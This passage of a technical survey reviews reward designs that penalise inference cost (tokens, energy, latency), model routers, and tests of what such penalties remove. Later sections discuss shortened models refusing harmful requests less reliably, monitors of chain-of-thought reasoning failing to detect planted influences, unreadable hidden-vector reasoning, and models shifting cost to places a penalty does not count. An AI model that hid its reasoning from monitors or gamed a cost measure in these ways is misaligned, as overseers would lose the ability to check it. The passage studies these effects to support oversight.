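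The study is small, with one puzzle, one 4-billion-parameter model and one run per setting. Singh warns that single runs can mislead. In another set of runs, the model trained at a middle setting lost its pacing while those trained at the settings on either side kept theirs, which Singh attributes to chance. Simulated time was also nearly proportional to the token count, so the experiment resembles the length instructions in L1 more than a test on a busy server.

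The accuracy figures also include late answers, which an operator with a real deadline would count as failures, so the 55% would fall considerably. Singh switched off a hard cut-off during training because cutting answers short can look like the model pacing itself. That was sensible for studying whether the model perceives time, but the experiment therefore didn't test the simplest reward for a firm deadline, which is 1 for a right answer on time and 0 for anything else.

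### When to pay for latency

The operator's cost of running parallel branches depends on how busy the server is. With a single user, the four branches can share each reading of the model's weights, so the answer takes 1,500 readings instead of 4,500. This saves energy as well as time, as it did in Kashaniyan and Jannesari's batching test. On a busy server, other users' requests already share those readings. Each branch takes a place another request could have used, and generating 4,500 tokens is 80% more work than generating a sequential answer of 2,500.

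Spreading branches over several GPUs can be expensive even for one user. In the ThreadWeaver timing test, four GPUs saved 20 seconds per problem. If the operator reserves all four, each problem takes up 569 GPU-seconds instead of 162. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is an extra 45 cents per problem, or about $80 for each hour of waiting saved. This is a high estimate, because branches could share one GPU and other requests could fill the idle time. The extra expense might be worth paying when an engineer is stuck on a fault, but not for a summary that runs overnight.

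A designer can build this choice into the reward by charging right answers for both quantities:

$$\lambda_{\text{path}}\, L_{\text{path}} + \lambda_{\text{total}}\, L_{\text{total}}.$$

The four-branch answer has a critical path 1,000 tokens shorter than the sequential answer's, but it uses 2,000 more tokens in total. It earns a higher reward when $\lambda_{\text{path}}$ is more than twice $\lambda_{\text{total}}$. Redundant branches always lower the reward, because they add to the total without shortening the path. For overnight work, $\lambda_{\text{path}}$ can be zero, which leaves only the penalty on total tokens. Neither ThreadWeaver nor Parason penalizes total tokens, so the combination of the two penalties still needs testing.

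The model from Lian and colleagues can still write its branches one after another, so an operator whose traffic varies doesn't have to choose between parallel and sequential generation during training. The same weights can run in parallel when the server is quiet and sequentially when it is full.

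## Training on measured energy by choosing the model

Energy use is hard to assign to single answers during RL, so a designer can instead measure a fixed set of models once and train only a router to choose among them. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (September 2026) does this with nine models, training the router on their measured GPU energy. Any saving comes from sending a question to a model that uses less energy, because the models themselves aren't trained to write shorter answers.

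### Logging every model on every question

The nine models run from a Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Only the two R1 models, at 8 and 32 billion, are reasoning models. The researchers ran all nine on about 3,000 questions from seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They logged whether each answer was right, how long it took and how much power the A100 GPU drew. Their script read the power every 200 ms and subtracted the GPU's idle power, so the energy of an answer is roughly

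$$E \approx \sum_t (P_t - P_{\text{idle}}) \times 0.2\ \text{s}.$$

Models can use very different amounts of energy to answer the same question. One question asks for the average of three friends' guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar. The 0.5-billion-parameter model solved it with 82 J, and the 8-billion-parameter R1 model solved it with 2,864 J. Llama 3.1 8B used 638 J and got it wrong.

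The router is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the question and writes a letter standing for one of the nine answering models. The researchers first trained it by imitation to choose, for each of 2,050 training questions, the model that had answered correctly with the least energy. They then trained it with GRPO, in which the router made several choices for the same question. They took the outcome of each choice from the log, so they never had to run the answering models again.

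Training the router took only 0.32 to 0.40 kWh. Logging the models' answers took more, about 10.7 kWh for the training questions alone, estimated from the average energies. Each model answered each question just once, so the router's training data can't be used to distinguish lucky answers from reliable ones.

The power readings also have known faults. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports that the built-in sensor on A100 and H100 GPUs samples power during only 25% of the running time. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) warns that Nvidia's standard tool averages power over a second by default and can badly under-report short bursts of work. Such errors can't explain a gap between 82 J and 2,864 J, but they could easily change the order of the three models that used the least energy, which averaged 92, 110 and 117 J on the held-out questions.

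### Why the reward uses ranks

For each question, the researchers order the $K$ models by energy, from $k = 1$ for the cheapest to $k = K$ for the most expensive. The reward is a gated penalty on that rank:

$$r = \begin{cases} 2 - \lambda z & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases} \qquad z = \frac{k-1}{K-1}.$$

If the pool contained only the three models in the jelly-bean example, and $\lambda$ were 0.4 as in the main run, the reward would be 2 for choosing the small Qwen, −1 for Llama and 1.6 for R1. The general formula also has terms for time and average power, but both had zero weight in every reported run.

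Ranks keep the penalty between 0 and $\lambda$ regardless of the energies, so it is on the same scale as correctness. They also give a few enormous outputs less weight than a penalty in joules would have. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16,106 J on the MATH-500 questions in the training set and 571 J on the held-out ones.

The drawback of this stability is that the reward ignores how much energy separates two ranks. Going by the held-out averages, replacing the 0.5-billion Qwen with the 7-billion one adds 190 J and moves up five ranks, for a penalty of 0.25. Replacing the 7-billion Qwen with the 8-billion R1 adds 3,846 J but moves up only two ranks, for a penalty of 0.10. If the Qwen is right 64% of the time, R1 has to be right only 66.4% of the time to earn a higher reward. The reward therefore penalizes each added joule least where energy rises fastest. The study didn't try using the logarithm of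 energy, which might work better because it would also limit the effect of outliers but would penalize a fifteenfold increase more than a threefold one.

### What the router saved

The main comparison is with UniRoute, from *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025). UniRoute sorts questions into clusters and, for each question, picks the model with the lowest sum of past error rate on that cluster and a cost term. The table gives results on 913 held-out questions, and its energy figures cover only the answering model.

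| Policy | Accuracy | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18.9% | 92 J |
| Always Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 282 J |
| Trained router, cheaper checkpoint | 58.4% | 812 J |
| Trained router, main checkpoint | 60.9% | 1,692 J |
| UniRoute | 61.8% | 2,192 J |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.0% | 3,698 J |
| Always DeepSeek-R1 8B | 79.1% | 4,128 J |
| Always DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.5% | 5,112 J |

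The trained router used 23% less energy than UniRoute and got about eight fewer questions right. The main checkpoint is one of 20 that the researchers scored on these same questions, so some of its lead may come from selection.

The second row is a bigger problem, because sending every question to the 7-billion Qwen gave higher accuracy than the trained router for a sixth of the energy. The researchers answer that this model scores only 26.2% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so it has a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. That is true, but an operator could do better than either policy by sending BBH questions to the 8-billion R1 and everything else to the 7-billion Qwen, which gives 70.9% accuracy at about 816 J in the logged results. The training logs show the same gap on BBH, so the operator could have found this rule before testing, though applying it requires recognising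 that kind of question. Routing can clearly save energy on this pool, but the trained router achieved little of the saving. On grade-school mathematics it scored 61.8% using 489 J per question, while the 7-billion Qwen scored 84.0% using 312 J.

The weight on energy didn't control the result very well either. Two RL runs used the same reward, with $\lambda = 0.3$, but started from different policies. One had first learned to choose the lowest-energy model that answered correctly, and it ended up sending every question to Llama 3.1 8B, for 57.3% accuracy at 297 J. The other had first learned to choose the largest model that answered correctly, and it reached 74.4% at 5,034 J, about 17 times as much energy.

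The main run also ended well short of the best available reward. Always choosing the 8-billion-parameter R1 would have earned at least 1.06 per question at $\lambda = 0.4$, even if it used the most energy of any model every time, while the trained router earned 0.72. A router that came closer to maximizing this reward might well have used more energy.

### The jump above 60% accuracy

The researchers describe a sharp transition near 60% accuracy. Routers below that level can use little energy, but those above it need far more because they call the reasoning models more often. Mathematics accounts for much of the increase. MATH-500 made up 13% of the held-out questions but about 52% of the main checkpoint's energy use.

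The make-up of the pool probably explains the jump. No model in it averages between 297 J and 4,128 J, and the best model at or below 297 J scores 64.0%. A router could in theory beat that by exploiting differences among the small models, but none of those tested did. The other way to score higher is to use R1. Sending a random share of questions to the 8-billion R1 and the rest to the 7-billion Qwen uses about 255 J per extra percentage point. At the trained router's 1,692 J, this random split would score about 69.5%. Only the nearest-neighbour router, which looks up how the models did on similar training questions, beat the random split at equal energy, by about 1.6 points. A pool that included a model of intermediate energy use might show no sharp jump.

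### What the joules leave out

The energy figures exclude the router's own use. Each decision took about 0.8 seconds. It used roughly 30 J in one measuring session and a few hundred joules in another, on the same type of GPU. At 300 J per decision, the saving over UniRoute would shrink from 23% to about 9%, before counting UniRoute's own small overhead. Choosing a model would also use more energy than an average answer from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. RL made the router faster. After imitation training alone, it took about 2.4 seconds to write out its reasoning and choice.

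Subtracting idle power changes the comparison between models, though it favours quick, small ones less than one might think. Suppose the GPU idles at 50 W. Counting that power would add 189 J to the average answer from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, tripling its energy, and 1,434 J to one from the 8-billion-parameter R1, an increase of 35%. Leaving it out is reasonable if the GPU would be on anyway, but harder to defend if the operator runs extra GPUs just to keep nine models ready.

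All the measurements come from one serving program, Ollama, on A100s, and replaying the log leaves out queues, model loading and simultaneous requests. Batching could change the totals considerably. When a router spreads traffic over nine models, each model has fewer requests to batch together, so each reading of its weights serves fewer requests. A busy service could therefore lose some of the energy saved by using small models.

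The reward also gives a wrong answer −1 whether it used 80 J or 16,000 J, so when all nine models fail on a question, it doesn't favor the one that uses the least energy. Counting energy only for correct answers makes sense for a reasoning model, which might otherwise learn to give up on hard problems. But a router should send a question that no model can answer to the model that uses the least energy. Because the log records all nine outcomes, a designer could penalize energy use on the questions that every model failed, without rewarding low-energy wrong answers on questions that some model can solve.

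### Learning the choice from human votes

An earlier router, *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024), used human preference to decide when a stronger model is worth its price. Its training started from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, and it learned to predict, from the question alone, the probability that a strong model's answer beats a weak model's. The router calls the strong model when this probability is at least $\alpha$. An operator can change $\alpha$ without retraining, whereas changing the cost weight in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* requires another training run. But $\alpha$ is the same for every question, so it doesn't account for some answers being much longer and more expensive than others.

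Fewer than 0.1% of the votes compared any given pair of models, so the researchers grouped models into tiers and learned from comparisons between tiers. They also added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, for around $700. The best router trained on both kinds of data closed half the quality gap between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 on MT Bench while sending 13.4% of questions to GPT-4, whereas a random router had to send 49%. At 2024 prices, GPT-4 cost about a hundred times as much per token as Mixtral.

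Training on human votes alone didn't work for other kinds of question. On grade-school mathematics, every router trained only on Arena votes did slightly worse than random, and adding the GPT-4 labels brought them above it. Chat preferences are a reasonable guide to choosing a model for chat, but an operator with other traffic needs labels from that traffic.

*Measured Joules, Learned Routes* includes a version of RouteLLM that scored 72.1% at 4,959 J. This version is a poor test of preference-based routing because the researchers trained it on correctness and let it choose only between the weakest model and the 32-billion-parameter R1.

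### Learning from energy while serving

Ziller, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *GreenServ*, dispense with the large log. Their router is a bandit, an algorithm that learns from the result of each choice as it goes and never sees what the other models would have done. It describes a question by its task type, topic cluster and reading difficulty, estimates each model's reward from those features, and adds a bonus for models it is still uncertain about. After the chosen model answers, the reward is

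$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{accuracy} - \lambda\times\text{energy},$$

with energy read from the GPU. A wrong answer therefore loses more if it used more energy, which fixes the problem of free failures.

With 16 models on one A100 and $\lambda = 0.4$, GreenServ reached a normalised accuracy of about 0.65 over 2,500 questions and used around 165 Wh, or 238 J per question. Choosing models at random scored 0.51 and used about 45% more energy. Always using the most accurate model gave higher accuracy than GreenServ but used over four times the energy. Task type was the only feature that helped much, which fits the simple BBH rule above. The researchers added a new model after 1,000 questions, and about 100 questions later GreenServ was sending it 20–25% of traffic.

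GreenServ takes about 8 ms to choose a model, roughly a hundredth of the time the trained language-model router takes. Its weakness is that it needs a correctness score for each answer. Ziller and colleagues tested it only on tasks with reference answers, one request at a time, and suggest user feedback or a judge model for open-ended work. A preference model could supply the score instead, which would directly combine human preference with measured energy, but they did not test this.

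### Choosing effort instead of a model

A router can also adjust one model's reasoning effort instead of switching between models. *Ares* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter router to pick low, medium or high effort for gpt-oss-20b at every step of an agent's task. Because the model stays the same, the agent can keep its KV cache instead of processing the whole history again, as switching models would require.

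The router first learned by imitation to choose the lowest effort that reliably reproduced the right action at each step. It then trained with GRPO, where the reward for completing a task was 5 points minus the average penalty per step (0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high). No penalty was deducted for failed tasks. On the retail part of TAU-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, the router completed 58.5% of tasks, compared with 54.8% for constant high effort, and used 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens.

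These charges track hardware cost even less closely than energy ranks do. On the retail tasks, constant high effort used about 42 times as many reasoning tokens per step as constant low effort (634 versus 15), but its charge is only five times as large. Because the charge is averaged over steps, a task that takes twice as many steps is not charged more. As with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a fixed choice was sometimes hard to beat. On the airline tasks, constant medium effort matched the router's 42.0% with about a quarter fewer tokens.

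*Route-and-Generate* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning formats. It ranks correct answers by efficiency, halves the bonus with each step down the ranking, and gives wrong answers nothing.

### Hardware readings in the answering model's own reward

Very little published work puts measured energy or time directly into the reward of the model that writes the answer. The closest is a time limit. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the time it spent generating plus the time its tools took. An answer after the limit $T$ earns nothing. A right answer at time $t$ earns its normal reward plus

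$$\lambda \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

The bonus for a correct answer grows as the model uses more of its time, from 71% of the full bonus at half the limit to 100% at the limit. This rewards the model for finishing on time but discourages it from finishing early. Given three-quarters of its usual time on AIME problems, the trained model finished 53.3% of them in time, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3-8B. Some of that gain may come from the million worked examples it was trained on before RL.

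In speech recognition, *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) penalizes the answering model itself for delay. The reward is one minus the word error rate, minus a penalty for how late the words appear, which applies only if enough of the words match. The delay is measured against the audio, so a slower GPU wouldn't change it.

*Learning to Draft* (2026) rewards throughput, but the policies it trains only control speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. *GREEN-CODE* (2025) trains an agent to save energy by stopping a model's computation before the last layer, but its reward counts layers instead of measuring energy. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) includes energy when scoring GPU programs that a language model writes. It estimates that energy from counts of hardware operations because the power sensor's readings are noisy.

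Measured energy might also be used to train a router that chooses the answering model's effort level. There are only a few fixed levels, so a developer could log the energy each one uses on every training question, as *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* does for models, and train a router like Yang and colleagues' on the log. A hand-written rule would be worth trying on the same log first. In *RequestRouter* (2026), which picks an inference mode for each request on a single GPU, simple rules made inference 2.38 times as fast at 0.47 times the energy. Perfect choices would have made it 2.41 times as fast at 0.45 times the energy, and the learned routers had substantially more overhead than the rules.

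## Checking what a cost penalty has removed

A cost penalty removes text when the penalty exceeds what the text adds to the quality reward, so nothing offsets the penalty on text that the quality reward doesn't measure. For example, a reward for correct final answers gives the model no credit for admitting doubt, refusing a dangerous request or writing reasoning that a person can follow.

Comparing the finished model with the starting one mixes the penalty's effect with changes that RL makes even without a cost term. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that RL on checkable answers can by itself make a model's reasoning more informative to someone monitoring it, depending on the training data. A control run with the same data and $\lambda = 0$ separates the two effects, but few of the studies below had one.

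### Hard problems

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, trained models that choose among listed options and give a probability for each. If a quick reading of the question leaves every option below 0.9, the model reasons before it decides. The RL reward for a reasoning trace of $L$ tokens is

$$r = S(p_1) - S(p_0) - 0.0001\,\max(0,\ L - B),$$

where $S$ scores the probabilities before reasoning ($p_0$) and after it ($p_1$), and $B$ is a token budget. The researchers tested the models on DecisionPivot, a set of computational questions in pairs that differ by one detail, which changes the answer. Pair accuracy counts a pair only if the model gets both questions right. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with the last three columns measured on ordinary questions held out from training.

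| Training | Pair accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Held-out tokens | Held-out traces that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60.4 | 74.4 | 1,140 | 89.5% |
| Budget 512 | 52.9 | 74.6 | 511 | 99.7% |
| Budget 2,048 | 59.2 | 74.3 | 677 | 99.3% |
| Budget 3,072 | 59.9 | 74.8 | 722 | 99.3% |
| No length penalty | 61.7 | 74.5 | 1,186 | 91.6% |

On DecisionPivot, the starting model wrote about 2,100 tokens per trace. The 512-token budget roughly halved that and lowered pair accuracy by 7.5 points, but held-out accuracy rose slightly, so testing only the held-out questions would have missed the loss. Training without the penalty gave the best pair accuracy but made the traces 40% longer, and about a third of them reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with a tenth under the 3,072-token budget. The researchers released the 3,072-token version. Its score was 0.4 points below the starting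 model, which is within the error, and 1.8 points below the run without a penalty. The 1.8-point gap is the better estimate of how much the penalty reduced accuracy.

The loss shows up when questions are grouped by how many tokens the starting model used. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. With the larger budget, the fall was 4.2 points. Some of the fall may be chance, since a trace that only just finished the first time might not finish on a second attempt even without training, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell more with the smaller budget.

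The 9-billion-parameter model had a different problem before RL, when 54% of its DecisionPivot traces never finished. Training with the 3,072-token budget raised its pair accuracy from 53.3% to 59.9%, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points on questions that had taken it 2,048 to 4,095 tokens. The sign to look for is therefore a fall in accuracy on the questions that used to take the most tokens, even when average accuracy is level or rising. If wrong answers are also getting shorter, the reward may be ranking short wrong answers above long right ones.

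### Self-checking

Reasoning models often recheck their own work, and some of this checking is unnecessary. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in answers to AIME problems. Correct answers contained fewer of them, and accuracy fell as the count rose. But answers to harder tests also contained more of these words, so difficulty could be causing both the checking and the errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing several answers to the same question. On mathematics, the shortest answer was correct more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. Cutting a long answer short might still not help, because a model may write more after it has already made a mistake.

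Yu and colleagues' method, ARLCP, charges right answers separately for reflection words and for length:

$$R = Q\,\big[1 - a\,\sigma(z_{\text{words}}) - (0.2 - a)\,\sigma(z_{\text{length}})\big].$$

Both $z$ values are standardised against the correct answers to the same problem, as in Arora and Zanette's reward. The weight $a$ is 0.05 for an answer with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. The researchers say this allows more reflection on complex problems, but the formula gives reflection the most weight in the answers that contain the most of it.

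On five mathematics tests, ARLCP shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 53.1% and raised average accuracy by 5.8 points. The length penalty alone shortened answers by 58.1% and raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while the reflection penalty alone shortened them by 29.6% and raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Penalizing reflection therefore seems to preserve more accuracy than penalizing length, although the length-only run also used a smaller total weight (0.05 instead of 0.2). The comparison did not include an RL run without either penalty, which would probably also have produced some of the 5.8-point gain.

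Counting words can't tell a useful check from a useless one. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, separate them by position. Checking a step before the model has a complete answer can change the result, but rechecking a complete answer rarely does. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.78% of the time. About 40% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled, whether or not it was right. Their reward charges only for that tail:

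$$R = Q\,(1 - \beta L_{\text{tail}}).$$

At $\beta = 0.0002$, a right answer with a typical tail of 1,400 tokens receives a reward of 0.72. Deleting all final checks would lower accuracy on that test by at most about four points, if every changed answer in the other 4% of cases was a correction.

The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 52.8% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. In the same comparison, the released DLER model, trained with simple truncation, scored 54.9% at almost the same length. The two models had different training runs, so these results don't show which penalty is better, but locating the waste precisely has yet to show a clear advantage over a plain length limit.

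*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) adjusts an existing length penalty according to what each passage does. A small text classifier labels passages as setting up the reasoning, carrying out calculations or revising the approach. The method lowers the penalty by 10% on passages that only set up the reasoning and raises it by 10% on exact repetitions. Answers became 3.13% shorter, and single-attempt accuracy stayed at 62.07%. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.08% to 87.67%. Changing only the penalty for repetition had almost no effect. The gain is small, but the 16-attempt measure is worth copying, because a penalty can make a model's attempts more alike without changing its average accuracy.

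A penalty can also change how a model approaches a task from the start. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelled word and asked it to count the errors. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After RL on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at once. When asked to work step by step, it went word by word again. Tasks like this, where skipping one item makes the answer wrong, are an easy way to test whether a penalty has made a model check less.

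### Calibration, facts and refusals

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. StartLux-Decision lost no calibration with its released budget. The 4-billion-parameter model's average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 9.0 to 8.1 points during RL. After a standard correction fitted on separate data, the gaps before and after RL were 3.1 and 3.2 points. The larger models showed no clear change. But StartLux-Decision's quality reward protects calibration because it scores probabilities directly. Rewards for correct answers alone and preference rewards don't protect it. Using a preference reward with a harsh length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues saw confidence rise and trivia accuracy fall.

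Calibration also depends on how the operator uses the scores. When Zhuang and colleagues used their 9-billion-parameter model to judge individual answers, 92% of those it scored at 80–90% were right, but when it picked the best of 32 answers, only 78% of the picks with scores in that range were right. A calibration test should therefore use the scores the same way the deployed system will.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of other behaviour. It compares shortened models with their originals on harmful requests, harmful tasks for agents, questions whose answer isn't in the supplied text, and exam questions in 29 languages.

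| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 |
| "Be concise" prompt | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Safety-aware preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

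The L1 models handled about 40 fewer of the 400 harmful requests safely, too many to attribute to chance. The agent result is weaker evidence because it rests on 176 variants of only 44 tasks. The L1 models improved slightly on the other two measures. L1 had the opposite pattern on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where safe responses barely changed but recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to about 35%. A designer can't assume that a loss found on one model will also occur on another.

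The study has no control trained without length pressure, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. Brevity may still be part of the cause, since just adding "Be concise" to the prompt lowered the safe share by almost six points. *SafeChain* (2025) also found that changing how long R1 models think at inference time affects their safety scores. The method in the last row of the table builds safety into its training data or objective. It had smaller losses than L1, but it shortened reasoning by only 19.3%, which could explain some of the difference.

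Other tests found little change. The Feron experiments, which did include a control with no penalty, used 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. Three penalised models refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often, but overall compliance changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. On 100 real chat prompts, a judge model detected no meaningful difference in hallucination, confusion, tone or the amount of information. A sample that small would miss a rare failure. In ARLCP's test on general-knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.4% to 64.1% while it used 41% fewer tokens.

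### Readable reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch unwanted behaviour. A model under pressure to be brief may leave out the sentence that reveals why it chose an answer, though a short trace can also be easier to follow than a rambling one. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give separate scores for coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). A cost penalty could improve legibility while reducing coverage, so a designer needs both scores.

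*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this worry. The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using ThinkPrune, L1 and Kimi's group length penalty separately. They ran L1 at three requested lengths, which gave 15 settings to compare with the original models.

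One test measured how well other models could predict a model's answer to a related question, with and without seeing its reasoning on the original. The score is the percentage by which seeing the reasoning reduces their error rate. If their accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, their error rate falls from 40% to 28%, which gives a score of 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With L1, the Olmo model's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, but its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

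Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. The original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others. After L1 training, at a requested length of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still cited glucose as the main factor, but a reader could no longer predict the model's answer from that.

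The other test planted an influence in the prompt and asked a monitor that read only the reasoning whether the influence had changed the answer. The monitor was scored from 0 to 1 on both catching real influence and avoiding false alarms. When the influence was the user's own opinions, the score for each trained model was at most 0.08 below that of its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The researchers also added misleading remarks to 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer. Here the score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but L1 at 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Some traces stopped mentioning the remark, and others cited it as agreeing with a conclusion the model presented as its own.

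The drop depended more on how far the reasoning had shrunk from the model's usual length than on how many tokens remained. L1 uses the same weights at every requested length, and Qwen3-4B lost little when asked for 3,000 tokens, so an operator who sees this problem may be able to fix it by asking for longer reasoning instead of retraining.

In the Feron experiments, models trained with different length-penalty weights, including zero, answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. Contrary to the worry, among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose reasoning stated reliance on the hint rose with the penalty. Choosing shorter answers of the kind the original model already wrote would explain only about 41% of the rise under the strongest penalty. Arora and Zanette had reported a fall, but they counted any mention of the hint, including mentions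 followed by a promise to ignore it. The newer measure is closer to what a monitor needs, but it covers only answers that switched, and a penalty can change which answers switch.

Earlier results are mixed too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study in which a word-count penalty had no consistent effect and another in which a penalty made models harder to monitor in toy tasks. Monitoring for simple influences still seems to work after moderate shortening in models of this size. None of these experiments used a long agent task, where a monitor has more to detect.

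### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models reason by feeding an internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing words. Each step can then carry more information than a token, but nobody can read the vector. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, used RL to decide how many of these steps a 1-billion-parameter model takes on school mathematics. A small added component chooses after each step whether to continue. If every answer in a group is right, the reward is higher for answers that took fewer steps. If only some are right, it is higher for right answers that took more steps.

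RL cut the average number of hidden reasoning steps from 6 to 1.76, while accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. In a variant that started with more steps, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%. The same base model with written reasoning scored 57.1% using about 29 tokens, so hidden reasoning used fewer tokens but was less accurate.

Some monitoring is still possible when a model's reasoning isn't written out. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors could tell when a hint had changed a small model's answer. The most consistent monitor was a classifier that read the model's internal activations as it wrote the answer, and it worked for both written and hidden reasoning. On mathematics, a monitor that read written reasoning could do as well, because the reasoning often didn't lead to the hinted answer. Translating hidden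 steps back into text and training a monitor on the result closed the gap on mathematics but not on general questions. These methods need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service normally lack. A cost term that rewards hidden steps therefore leaves only the developer able to do checks that any reader could do on written reasoning.

### Cost moved elsewhere

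A model can lower the measured cost by moving work to a place the cost term doesn't count. DeepSeek's penalty covers only reasoning tokens, so it would not count reasoning written in the final answer. Tool use can also reduce tokens while increasing time, as it did in AlphaDiana's runs. Redundant branches in parallel reasoning are another form of the same problem.

Reporting only reasoning length can leave out a large part of the inference cost. Chang and colleagues report average reasoning lengths of 2,011 to 2,417 tokens for six shortened models, but the same models' total output averaged about 2,440 to 4,060 tokens. Arora and Zanette's model had the widest gap. The reasoning averages probably exclude answers that hit the length limit, so the gap isn't all final-answer text, but the operator also pays for those unfinished answers.

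Users can also end up doing work the model skips. In the Feron experiments, a heavily penalised Qwen3-4B had to move one method out of a class and return the complete program. It made the change, then often stopped before copying the methods that came after. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed editing, performance recovered fully. The model omitted only text that already existed, but a user who wanted a working file would have to paste it back or ask again. A judge model found no sign in the reasoning of a decision to leave out the remaining methods.

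If a user can recognise a right answer and retries until they get one, and the attempts are independent, the expected number of tokens per solved problem is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that solves a hard problem 30% of the time with 2,000 tokens needs about 6,700 tokens per success. If a penalty halves the length but cuts the success rate to 10%, the model needs 10,000. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that the accuracy of a single answer peaks at an intermediate length, while the accuracy of the most common of several answers keeps rising as reasoning gets longer. A penalty tuned on single answers may therefore be too strong for a system that uses the most common answer.

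### An order for the tests

The tests that need the fewest resources come first, because failing one is reason enough to lower $\lambda$ before running the others. Each test compares the starting model, the control run with no cost term and the penalised model.

1. Before training, run the starting model twice on a fixed set of problems and save every answer. The difference between the two runs shows how much change to expect from chance.
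2. After training, compare accuracy within groups of problems sorted by the starting model's answer length, and count unfinished answers.
3. Add up everything the operator pays for on complete tasks, including final answers, tool calls, turns and retries.
4. Give the model tasks that require checking every item, and measure success over 16 attempts as well as one.
5. Test calibration, unanswerable questions, harmful requests and each language the service supports.
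6. If anyone relies on the reasoning for oversight, plant known influences and measure how often monitors find them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses twelve such tasks and three different monitors, which guards against a result that depends on one monitor's habits.

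## Evaluating the trade-off between accuracy and cost

A cost term usually makes answers shorter and often makes them slightly less accurate, so judging whether the training was worthwhile requires measuring both accuracy and cost. It also requires testing several values of the cost weight λ, because a higher λ shortens answers further and each value gives a different combination of accuracy and cost. These combinations form the method's accuracy–cost curve. Two methods' curves can cross, in which case the better method depends on how much the operator can spend.

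### Running a fair test

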